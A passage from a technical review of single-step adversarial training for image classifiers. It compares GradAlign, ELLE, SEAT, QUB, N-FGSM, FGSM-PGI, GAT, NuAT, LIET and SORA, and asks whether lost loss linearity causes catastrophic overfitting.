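At a radius of 8/255, PGD-2 was 0.9 points more robust than GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 points more robust on SVHN. It is also roughly twice as fast. PGD-2 needs three passes per batch and no double backpropagation, while GradAlign takes about three times as long as FGSM training, the equivalent of six passes.

PGD-2 fails at larger radii, where GradAlign stays stable. Combining the two gave 29.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 31.3% on SVHN at 12/255. The SVHN result was seven percentage points higher than GradAlign with a single step. At 8/255, where PGD-2 doesn't collapse, adding GradAlign brought no benefit.

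This reply holds for PGD-2, but it omits the most relevant competitor, PGD with about five steps, which takes as long to train as GradAlign. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested only two and ten steps. Their results show that GradAlign is safer than a faster method at large radii, but not that it beats a multi-step search that takes equally long.

### ELLE: comparing losses instead of gradients

Abad Rocamora and colleagues wanted to keep GradAlign's protection without double backpropagation. Estimating GradAlign's two gradients from loss values, by changing one pixel value at a time, would take 6,146 evaluations for a single CIFAR-10 image. They replaced the penalty instead. If a function is linear, its value at a point between two others is the weighted average of the values at those points. ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement) draws two random points in the box, xₐ and x_b, and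 a random weight α between 0 and 1, and checks whether the loss has this property:

$$x_c=(1-\alpha)x_a+\alpha x_b,\qquad E_{\mathrm{lin}}=\big(\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)\big)^2$$

The training objective is the loss on the FGSM examples plus λE_lin. The penalty contains loss values but no gradients, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to update the weights.

In the one-pixel example, a perturbation δ changes the loss by 3·sin(πδ/ε). Suppose ELLE draws the original image and the edge of the box at δ = ε, with α = ½. The loss change is zero at both points, so the interpolated change at the midpoint is also zero. The true change there is 3, so the penalty is 9. If ELLE instead draws the two opposite edges, the midpoint is the original image. The change is then zero at all three points, so the penalty is zero even though the loss is nonlinear. A single draw is therefore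 unreliable, but each image gets a new one in every epoch.

A Taylor expansion shows what the penalty measures. Let v = xₐ − x_b, so that xₐ = x_c + αv and x_b = x_c − (1 − α)v. With the gradient and the Hessian H both taken at x_c,

$$\begin{aligned}\ell(x_a)&=\ell(x_c)+\alpha\,v^{\top}\nabla\ell+\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv+\dots\\ \ell(x_b)&=\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,v^{\top}\nabla\ell+\tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv+\dots\end{aligned}$$

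Multiply the first line by 1 − α and the second by α, and add them. The gradient terms cancel, and the two curvature terms combine into α(1 − α)/2. This leaves

$$\ell(x_c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x_a)-\alpha\,\ell(x_b)=-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv+O(\|v\|_\infty^3)$$

vᵀHv is the second directional derivative of the loss along v, which measures how strongly the loss curves along the line between the two random points. ELLE therefore penalizes curvature without computing a second derivative. The derivation assumes that the loss is three times differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks, but E_lin still reflects their kinks because it compares points a finite distance apart.

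The factor α(1 − α)/2 is at most 1/8, and the penalty squares it, so E_lin is tiny and λ has to be large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000. On CIFAR-10, networks still collapsed with λ at 100 or 1,000. A value of 100,000 prevented the collapse but made the networks less robust at small radii.

E_lin can also be used to detect catastrophic overfitting. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, E_lin and gradient misalignment both rose sharply just as accuracy under a 20-step attack fell. With ELLE, both measures stayed close to zero and robust accuracy rose steadily.

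### Switching the penalty on only when needed

In the first 15 epochs of that FGSM run, E_lin was ten times larger than under ELLE, yet the network had not collapsed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues concluded that training doesn't need the penalty all the time, and designed an adaptive version, ELLE-A. It starts with λ = 0 and keeps a list of all earlier values of E_lin. If the value for the current batch is more than two standard deviations above their average, ELLE-A sets λ to its maximum. Otherwise it multiplies λ by a constant slightly below 1.

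With a constant of 0.99, λ halves in about 69 batches and falls to 2% of its maximum within one CIFAR-10 epoch, unless another jump resets it. The jumps became more frequent as the radius grew, as expected if larger boxes make it harder to keep the loss linear.

### Time and memory

Training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE or ELLE-A, and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE added 24% to FGSM's training time, and GradAlign more than tripled it.

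ELLE saves less arithmetic than these times suggest. For every image, it runs three extra points forward through the network and then backpropagates through them, which brings its total to about five passes, roughly the same as GradAlign. But a GPU can process the three points in parallel because none depends on another's result, whereas GradAlign has to finish computing its gradients before it can differentiate them again.

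This parallelism should help less when the processor is already busy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found FGSM and ELLE similarly fast on a wide network, but You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, got a less favourable result on different hardware. ELLE-A took 8.5 hours to train a wide network on CIFAR-10, while two single-step methods without a linearity penalty took 3.4 and 5.0 hours. GradAlign took 20.8 hours.

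The three extra points also take up memory, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider ELLE's main limitation. Earlier linearity penalties need only one extra point per image. A lighter variant, ELLE-2p, needs two because it reuses the FGSM example as one of the two endpoints. It also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10. However, it checks linearity only on lines that end at the FGSM example. Abad Rocamora and colleagues constructed a loss with two different linear pieces that passes this test perfectly because every such line stays within one piece.

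### ELLE, GradAlign and PGD-10 side by side

ELLE and GradAlign belong to the same CIFAR-10 comparison as the LLR and CURE re-runs, with three seeds per method.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78 ± 0.95% | 59.73% | 18.28 ± 0.17% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32 ± 0.04% | 59.21% | 18.03 ± 0.15% |
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66 ± 0.21% | 44.35% | 17.46 ± 1.71% |
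| PGD-10 | 79.11% | 46.95 ± 0.11% | 59.64% | 24.77 ± 0.26% |

At 8/255, ELLE-A nearly matches GradAlign's robustness in well under half the time, and both are within three points of PGD-10. At 16/255, every linearity method is more than six points behind PGD-10, including CURE and the version of LLR with a random δ. ELLE loses this robustness without gaining clean accuracy, which is practically the same as PGD-10's.

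GradAlign probably did worse here than it could have. Its clean accuracy at 16/255 varied by 15 points between runs, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured 20.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for their own networks at this radius. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say GradAlign should be able to achieve results similar to ELLE's, but they couldn't find settings that did so at large radii. At 26/255 they tried seven values of λ, and all except λ = 1 led to either a collapse or a network that gives the same answer for every image.

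One of the failures shows a weakness of measuring gradient alignment by cosine similarity. With λ = 8, the networks ended up giving a constant answer. A constant loss is perfectly linear, so E_lin fell towards zero. But the gradients of such a network are close to zero and their directions are mostly noise, so GradAlign's misalignment measure rose to 1, and the penalty was largest when there was no curvature left to remove. However, the original GradAlign runs at 24/255 and 32/255 trained without a collapse at λ = 2 with a lower learning rate, so the combination of settings may be the cause.

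ELLE was more dependable than GradAlign across datasets. On SVHN at 8/255, GradAlign's average robust accuracy was 27.9% with a standard deviation of 19.6 points, which is consistent with two runs near 42% and one near zero. Its results on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 show the same pattern, and at 10/255 its robust accuracy on that dataset was zero. ELLE and ELLE-A did not collapse at any radius tested on the three datasets, including radii up to 26/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

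At the largest radii, though, avoiding a collapse preserves little robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 26/255, ELLE-A kept 12.3% robust accuracy and PGD-10 kept 14.4%, both only slightly better than guessing. On SVHN at 8/255, where robustness is still substantial, ELLE-A reached 42.6%, more than ten points below PGD-10's 53.0%. GradAlign had shown about the same gap on SVHN four years earlier.

ELLE also did not collapse during long training, whether for 200 epochs or for 1,000 epochs at radii of 18/255 and above. In the 200-epoch runs, ELLE-A lost its advantage over ELLE and ended with lower accuracy under a 20-step attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, which a weaker penalty apparently restrains less.

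On ImageNet, the penalty again helped only where FGSM training alone collapsed. At a perturbation size of 2/255, FGSM training alone gave 42.6% robust accuracy and ELLE-A gave 41.5%. At 8/255, FGSM alone gave 5.2% and ELLE-A gave 12.4%.

Like GradAlign, ELLE depends on adversarial examples. Without them, it reached only 5.1% robust accuracy on SVHN at 12/255, compared with 32.2% for the full method. It also can't make up for a poor training objective. Adding ELLE-A to a single-step version of TRADES prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from zero to 17.6%.

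### SEAT: penalizing the error at the training example

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* introduces SEAT, which uses the same linearity error as LLR but measures it at the adversarial example already used for training. SEAT starts from a random point in the box and takes one step of 1.25ε to raise both the linearity error and the margin loss, which is the highest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. It then updates the weights to minimize the cross-entropy loss on this example plus half the linearity error.

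The full version, SEAT-FL, adds "flooding", which replaces the training loss L with |L − b| + b, where b is a chosen level. When L falls below b, updates push it back up.

All the networks in the comparison were PreActResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Epochs | Minutes per epoch | PGD-50, ten restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 30 | 3.3 | 46.8% | 44.1% |
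| SEAT | 30 | 1.5 | 49.6% | 44.3% |
| SEAT-FL | 30 | 1.5 | 50.9% | 45.8% |
| PGD-7 | 100 | 5.4 | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 100 | 13.2 | 49.0% | 46.4% |

The paper claims to match ten-step training with 3% of the computation, but this figure compares 30 epochs of SEAT with 100 epochs of TRADES. Per epoch, SEAT took 11% as long as TRADES and 28% as long as PGD-7. The PGD-7 baseline is also weak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 networks reached 50.0% accuracy under the same kind of attack after only 30 epochs, so the longer schedule may have reduced the baseline's robustness as well as increasing its training time. SEAT-FL beats TRADES under PGD but is slightly behind it under AutoAttack.

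An epoch of SEAT took only 15% longer than an epoch of FGSM training. This is hard to explain, because SEAT's penalty contains the gradient at the original image, and an exact weight update therefore requires double backpropagation. Treating that gradient as a constant would avoid this step, but the update would then omit part of the penalty's effect.

The ablations are better evidence for the penalty itself. Removing the linearization penalty from SEAT-FL lowered accuracy under AutoAttack the most, by 3.6 points (from 45.8% to 42.2%). Removing either flooding or the special attack lowered it by 1.5 points, to 44.3%.

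The theory behind SEAT is unsound, so any support for the method has to come from its experiments. The proof bounds the linearity error by assuming that the higher-order terms of the loss are negligible, but those terms are the linearity error. It also uses the inequality ‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁/√n, which holds in the opposite direction. A gradient with a single nonzero entry is a counterexample.

### A quadratic bound on the adversarial loss

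You and Lee leave the search for perturbations alone and change the loss that training minimizes. Their starting point is that cross-entropy has limited curvature as a function of the network's outputs, however strongly the outputs themselves bend as the pixels change. Let Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the change in the outputs, p the predicted probabilities for the unaltered image, and y a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A Taylor expansion in the outputs gives

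$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+(p-y)^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H_\nu\,\Delta\;\le\;\ell(x)+(p-y)^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac14\,\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

H_ν is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, at a point between the two output vectors. If qᵢ is the probability of class i at that point, the absolute values in row i of H_ν add up to 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), which is at most ½. So no eigenvalue exceeds ½, which gives the factor ¼. The right-hand side is the quadratic upper bound (QUB) loss.

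For small perturbations, the middle term is approximately δᵀ∇ℓ(x), the change that a linear loss would predict. LLR penalizes the size of a similar quantity using double backpropagation. QUB computes the middle term from the outputs at two points, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is p − y. The last term penalizes any change in the outputs.

The bound can be quite loose. For example, if a perturbation changes a two-class network's outputs from (2, 0) to (0, 0) on an image of the first class, the true loss rises from 0.13 to 0.69, while the bound is 0.13 + 0.24 + 1 = 1.37. The bound also applies only to the perturbation that the search has found, so if a single step misses a worse one, QUB doesn't bound the loss at that worse perturbation.

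On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, You and Lee added QUB to existing methods, using a ResNet-18 and keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation images.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean with QUB | AutoAttack with QUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 45.75% | 79.75% | 47.33% |
| ELLE-A | 82.14% | 43.52% | 77.60% | 45.51% |
| PGD-10 | 81.53% | 48.33% | 80.24% | 49.91% |

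QUB made all three more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. It helped PGD-10 and GradAlign equally, so the gap between them stayed at 2.6 points. A version that shifts gradually from QUB to the ordinary loss during training preserved more accuracy on unaltered images but usually gained less robustness. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, was generally smaller with QUB, which suggests that penalizing changes in the outputs also makes the loss smoother.

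QUB cannot compensate for a poor search for adversarial examples. Adding it to FGSM with a random start lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.3% to 38.5%, perhaps because it smooths the loss around misleading examples, as You and Lee suggest. QUB also helps less at larger radii, where its bound is looser. With PGD-10, the gain fell from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255.

Some of the reported figures need checking. For N-FGSM, a single-step method with strong random noise, the paper reports both 45.2% and 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for the same dataset, network and radius. This difference is larger than any gain in the table above. On Tiny-ImageNet, ELLE-A with QUB and N-FGSM with QUB have identical results on all five accuracy measures, which looks like a copying error. On CIFAR-100 with a wide network, the gradual version of QUB lowered ELLE-A's accuracy under AutoAttack from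 22.9% to 18.6%, so the improvement to ELLE-A on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other settings.

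## Single-step training without a linearity penalty

GradAlign and ELLE keep single-step training stable, but they take extra computation and need a well-chosen λ. Other methods prevent the collapse with less computation by changing where the attack starts or how far it goes, or by training the network to give similar outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. If these methods work as well, an explicit linearity penalty is unnecessary. But linearity could still matter, because some of them make the loss nearly linear without aiming for it.

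### A random starting point

Wong and colleagues noticed that free adversarial training resists PGD even though each of its steps is a full FGSM step. Its steps start from the perturbations of the previous batch, which have little to do with the new images. They guessed that any nonzero starting point would help, and tried the simplest one:

1. Draw a random δ for each image, uniform in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
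3. Move every pixel value by α = 1.25ε along the sign of its gradient, and clip δ to the box.
4. Update the weights on the perturbed images.

This method takes two passes per batch, like plain FGSM training. The evaluation used a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and attacked with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
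|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 training | | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues say the method is as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported, but it is 4.6 points lower than that of the PGD-7 network that Wong and colleagues trained themselves.

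Their headline speed-up needs a similar correction, because most of it comes from a learning rate that rises and then falls, and from lower-precision arithmetic. They reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, while the original PGD training took about 80 hours on the same hardware. With both changes, PGD-7 took 17 minutes. On ImageNet at 4/255, single-step training with a random start reached 30.2% robust accuracy in 12 hours, compared with 31.1% in 52 hours for free training.

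A separate test on MNIST shows that the robustness can be real. Wong and colleagues used a solver to compute the exact robust accuracy of two small networks at a radius of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The network trained with a random start scored 96.8%, and the PGD-trained one 96.7%.

Their explanation is that the training examples must cover the whole box. FGSM from the original image moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so a network can learn to resist changes of that size and no others. As evidence, they point out that PGD attacks on collapsed networks tend to end further inside the box than attacks on robust ones. The failure at a step size of 16/255, or 2ε, also fits this explanation, because a step that large ends at a corner of the box from any starting point.

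### Shorter perturbations instead of varied ones

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reject this explanation. Their PGD-10 training stayed robust even when they pushed every perturbation to a corner, so variety can't be essential. They argue that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. Each pixel value starts at a random place between −ε and ε, moves by α towards one side and stops if it reaches the limit. Averaging the squared end positions gives a bound on the expected length:

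$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

For images with many pixels, the bound is almost exact. With α = 1.25ε, the expected length is about 0.89√d·ε, while plain FGSM always produces a perturbation of length √d·ε. With α = 2ε, the formula also gives √d·ε, so a random start with that step size does not shorten the perturbation. The collapse at 16/255 in the table therefore fits this explanation as well as the earlier one.

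To separate the effects of randomness and perturbation length, Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the randomness and kept the shorter length. At a radius of 8/255, the recommended random start gives perturbations about as long as those of plain FGSM with a step size of 7/255. Training with this shorter step reached 45.35 ± 0.48% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60 ± 0.19% for the random start and 36.35 ± 1.74% for full-length FGSM. They stopped all of these runs early, before any collapse, so the comparison shows that a shorter step matches the random start's best robustness, but not whether training would stay stable for as long.

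On CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest radius at which training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Stopping early saves some robustness at larger radii, but at 16/255 robust accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10. Early stopping also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training before it collapsed, the network classified only 71% of them correctly.

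### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

If long perturbations cause the collapse, adding more noise should make it worse. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found the opposite. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping, and attacks the noisy image:

$$x'=x+\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta),\qquad \eta_i\ \text{uniform in}\ [-2\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon]$$

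The noise can be twice the radius, and N-FGSM doesn't clip the result to the box. At a radius of 8/255, a pixel value can therefore change by up to 24/255 in training. Clipping would cancel much of the attack, because the noise alone pushes a quarter of the pixel values past the limit in the gradient's direction, and the FGSM step would have no effect on those values after clipping.

The average squared length of these perturbations is d(4ε²/3 + ε²), so a typical one is about 1.53√d·ε long, roughly one and a half times the length of an FGSM perturbation. Even measured from the noisy image, where N-FGSM computes the gradient, the distance is √d·ε, the same as for FGSM. Yet training did not collapse, so perturbation length can't fully explain collapse.

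De Jorge and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using a PreActResNet-18, three seeds and a 50-step attack with ten restarts. Robust accuracy was:

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 46.08 ± 0.18% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 48.12 ± 0.07% | 36.43 ± 0.16% | 27.67 ± 0.93% |
| GradAlign | 48.14 ± 0.15% | 34.51 ± 0.63% | 26.64 ± 0.27% |
| PGD-2 | 49.58 ± 0.08% | 38.13 ± 0.15% | 9.60 ± 13.37% |
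| PGD-10 | 51.33 ± 0.31% | 39.93 ± 0.50% | 32.22 ± 0.64% |

N-FGSM matches or slightly beats GradAlign in about a third of the training time, with similar clean accuracy. This is the strongest practical argument against an explicit linearity penalty. N-FGSM doesn't replace multi-step training, though, because it is behind PGD-10 by 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.6 points at 16/255.

In N-FGSM, the noise and the attack step have to be in proportion. With noise up to ε and a step of 1.25ε, it reached 49.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. With the same noise and a step of 1.5ε, training collapsed. Training without noise collapsed even with larger steps, and training with noise alone gave little robustness except at small radii.

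The default settings also failed in some of the harder cases. De Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise for CIFAR-10 at 16/255 on a wide network, and shorten the step for SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. They also had to increase the noise for SVHN at 12/255 with the smaller network. GradAlign was even harder to tune. They found no setting that made it competitive on SVHN with the wide network at radii of 6/255 or more.

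Long training caused robust overfitting, a milder problem than collapse. Robust accuracy peaked at 48.5% and then fell to 36.6% by the end of the schedule, although accuracy on attacked training images stayed high. Robust accuracy fell just as much with GradAlign. GradAlign's usual λ of 0.2 did not prevent a collapse on this schedule, so de Jorge and colleagues had to triple it.

On ImageNet at 6/255, robust accuracy was 17.1% with N-FGSM, 16.5% with a random start and 0.1% with plain FGSM. At the same radius, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that training collapsed with a random start but not with plain FGSM. Together, the results suggest that 6/255 is close to the limit of stable single-step training on ImageNet, where chance or details of the schedule can determine whether training collapses.

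N-FGSM has no linearity penalty, but it appears to produce a nearly linear loss. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image, along the FGSM direction and a random one. The surface was nearly flat or evenly sloped for N-FGSM and GradAlign, and heavily distorted for the two collapsed methods. They suggest that strong noise implicitly smooths the loss, and cite earlier theory that connects training on noisy data with a penalty on steepness. A plot of two directions is weaker evidence than a measurement over the whole box, but it suggests that N-FGSM achieves the same linearity without needing the penalty.

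### Starting from earlier perturbations

A start can also carry information from earlier in training. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, begin with the observation that two-step PGD is just FGSM with a good starting point, and that it did not collapse in their 110-epoch run at 8/255. Their method, FGSM-PGI, gets its starting point from old perturbations, so it needs no extra gradient. They tried three sources:

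- the perturbations of the previous batch, which belong to other images;
- the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch;
- a running sum of the signs of the same image's gradients over all epochs, in which older signs count for less.

FGSM-PGI also penalizes the squared difference between the network's outputs at the start δ₀ and at the finished perturbation δ:

$$\ell(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x+\delta_0)\big\|_2^2$$

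Jia and colleagues tested each part separately. The table gives the accuracy of the final ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Starting point | Without output penalty | With output penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| Previous batch | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Previous epoch | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Running sum | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| Training time | 51 minutes | 73 minutes |

Either the penalty or starting from the previous epoch's perturbation is enough to prevent the collapse. With the penalty, starting from a random perturbation works just as well, so most of the robustness comes from the penalty. The best version matches multi-step training, which reached 48.9% in 265 minutes.

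The extra two points from the running sum are hard to explain. Each epoch multiplies the old sum by 0.3 and adds the new sign, which is +1 or −1. All earlier signs together contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, so they can never reverse the new one. The published update uses only the sign of this sum, so it gives the same starting points as the previous-epoch version. The difference must come from chance or from code details that the formulas leave out.

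The theoretical argument for the method is inconclusive because it assumes that the attack ends within a Euclidean distance of ε from its starting point, while a full sign step can move a CIFAR-10 image 55 times that distance.

Keeping one perturbation per image also takes a lot of memory. ImageNet would require storing more than 150 billion numbers, so Jia and colleagues used the previous batch's perturbations instead. At 8/255 this gave 14.3% robust accuracy, while with the random start robust accuracy fell to zero.

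The output penalty discourages bends between δ₀ and δ, which probably makes the loss more linear, but the paper's main experiments don't measure linearity.

### Asking for constant outputs

Two earlier methods rely on the output penalty more directly, by comparing the perturbed image with the original. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, introduced guided adversarial training, or GAT. It adds the squared distance between the two outputs to the loss:

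$$\ell(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack takes a step to increase this sum, and the weight update then reduces it. The attack starts from random noise because the distance is zero at the original image and has no gradient there.

*Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, introduces the successor, NuAT. It collects the output changes of a whole batch in a matrix, with one row per image, and penalizes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm is never smaller than the matrix's Euclidean size, and it is larger when the outputs of different images change in different directions, by a factor of up to √10 with ten classes.

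Both penalties push the network towards being locally constant, meaning that its outputs don't change anywhere in the box. This is a stronger condition than linearity, because a constant loss has zero slope as well as zero linearity error. A network that fully met this condition would be robust without any further training on adversarial examples.

But the penalty is measured at only one perturbation per image, so it has the same weakness as FGSM training. In the one-pixel sine example, a penalty measured at δ = ε would be zero, and the harmful peak at ε/2 would remain.

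Experiments at larger radii agree with this reasoning. De Jorge and colleagues trained GAT and NuAT on CIFAR-10 with their default attacks, and then with N-FGSM as the attack. Robust accuracy under the 50-step attack was:

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 50.98% | 14.93 ± 9.26% | 1.25% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 17.54 ± 8.82% | 3.29% |
| N-FGSM + GAT penalty | 51.80% | 38.71% | 27.87% |
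| N-FGSM + NuAT penalty | 51.12% | 38.24% | 29.19% |

At 8/255, the GAT penalty adds 3.7 points to N-FGSM and the NuAT penalty adds 3.0, which brings both about level with PGD-10 under this attack. At 12/255 and 16/255, the penalties fail without the noise, which is needed to keep training stable.

These methods don't reliably keep the loss linear either. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, Jia and colleagues measured 27.5% accuracy for NuAT under 10-step PGD, 20.2% under 50-step PGD and 11.3% under AutoAttack. A network trained with multi-step PGD scored 29.6%, 28.9% and 25.5% under the same attacks. If NuAT's loss had been nearly linear, the 40 extra PGD steps would have made little difference.

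The penalties also add training time. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Jia and colleagues, GAT and NuAT took about twice as long as FGSM with a random start, but much less time than GradAlign.

### Removing the label from the perturbation

FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbed image contains a trace of that label. A network can lower its training loss by recognizing this trace instead of the object. This would explain why collapsed networks can classify FGSM examples better than unaltered images, since the FGSM attack at test time also uses the correct label. PGD computes its perturbation differently and doesn't leave the same trace.

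*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* builds on this idea and proposes a method called LIET. The paper reports that after a collapse, the label information in some perturbations transfers to other images. The network responds to the added pattern whichever image it is on, which is good evidence that it has learned to recognize the pattern itself.

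LIET's penalty is similar to GAT's. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes it as a version of the squared output difference that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the network has to give similar predictions with and without the perturbation, it gains little from using label information in the perturbation. Training with LIET takes 1.31 times as long as FGSM training.

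This kind of penalty doesn't guarantee stability. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* also adds a squared output penalty to its own single-step attack, and one of three training runs still collapsed.

Like GAT, LIET pushes towards a constant loss, though it doesn't aim for a linear one. The two accounts of the collapse may also describe the same event. To respond strongly to a faint pattern, a network must change its output sharply over a short distance, which makes the loss nonlinear.

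### Steps that adapt to the curvature

The newest of these methods responds to curvature during the attack. *SORA* first examines a collapsed network trained at a fixed radius of 8/255. The network's accuracy under FGSM fell sharply for a step of 2/255 but stayed high for 6/255. For steps in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The network had learned to resist particular step sizes, much as in the sine example, which the paper calls "epsilon overfitting".

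A natural remedy is to vary the step. De Jorge and colleagues had already tried a very crude version, multiplying the perturbations from the random-start method by random fractions between 0 and 1. This prevented the collapse at every radius they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The multiplication also shortens the perturbations, so the result doesn't show whether the variation or the shorter length prevented the collapse.

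SORA chooses the range of its steps from the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the random starting point, p = sign(g) the direction of the step, and g′ the gradient at the finished adversarial example. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and pᵀg′ at the end. SORA keeps a running average r of their ratio and uses it to set the longest step for the next batch:

$$r\approx\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^*=\min\!\Big(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}\Big)$$

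If the loss is linear, r is 1 and SORA uses the maximum, α_max. If the slope falls along the step, the formula estimates where the slope would reach zero, which is the peak of the loss if the loss is quadratic. For example, if the slope halves over a step of length α₀, it should reach zero at 2α₀. In the one-pixel sine example, with α₀ = ε, the slope at the end of the step is the negative of the slope at the start, so r = −1 and α* = ε/2, where the harmful peak lies.

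For each batch, SORA draws a separate step size for every pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α*. Because r is averaged over many images, the step sizes suit the typical curvature rather than that of each image. The method adds almost no computation, because the backward pass for the weight update also yields g′, as in free training.

The same two gradients provide a warning signal called PertAlign, the cosine between g and g′. For a small step of size α, and with H again the matrix of second derivatives,

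$$1-\mathrm{PertAlign}\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_\perp\|_2^2,\qquad h=\frac{Hp}{\|g\|_2}$$

where h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g. PertAlign therefore falls when curvature turns the gradient away from its original direction. It resembles GradAlign's measure but takes its second gradient at the training example instead of a random point. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, both measures began to fall around batch 3,775, while the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. A developer would have had about 50 batches in which to intervene.

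SORA doesn't penalize curvature, but PertAlign stayed stable throughout SORA's CIFAR-10 run, while it dropped towards zero under plain FGSM. By this measure, the gradient's direction stayed nearly constant along the attack in SORA's run. GradAlign enforces this part of linearity with its penalty.

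## Whether lost linearity causes the collapse

In a collapse, linearity and robustness disappear at almost the same time. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that the linearity error changes drastically when single-step training collapses, while it stays negligible throughout multi-step TRADES training. These observations don't show which change causes the other. Lost linearity could be the cause of catastrophic overfitting, an intermediate step, or a symptom of something else.

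### What linearity guarantees

Part of the question has a mathematical answer. Let g be the loss gradient at an image and γ the linearity error. No perturbation in the box can raise the loss above ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and the loss at the FGSM example is at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;-\;\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\;\le\;2\gamma$$

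In a collapse, the left-hand side becomes large because PGD finds harmful perturbations that FGSM misses, so the linearity error must be large too. FGSM training therefore can't collapse while the loss stays close to linear throughout the box.

This leaves open what makes the loss non-linear and whether non-linearity always leads to collapse. The three possible roles of non-linearity lead to different predictions. If non-linearity starts the collapse, a linearity penalty removes the cause. If it is an intermediate step, a penalty prevents the collapse but leaves the underlying cause in place, so the penalty has to be stronger where that cause is stronger, and removing the cause would make the penalty unnecessary. If non-linearity is only a symptom, some networks should lose linearity and stay robust.

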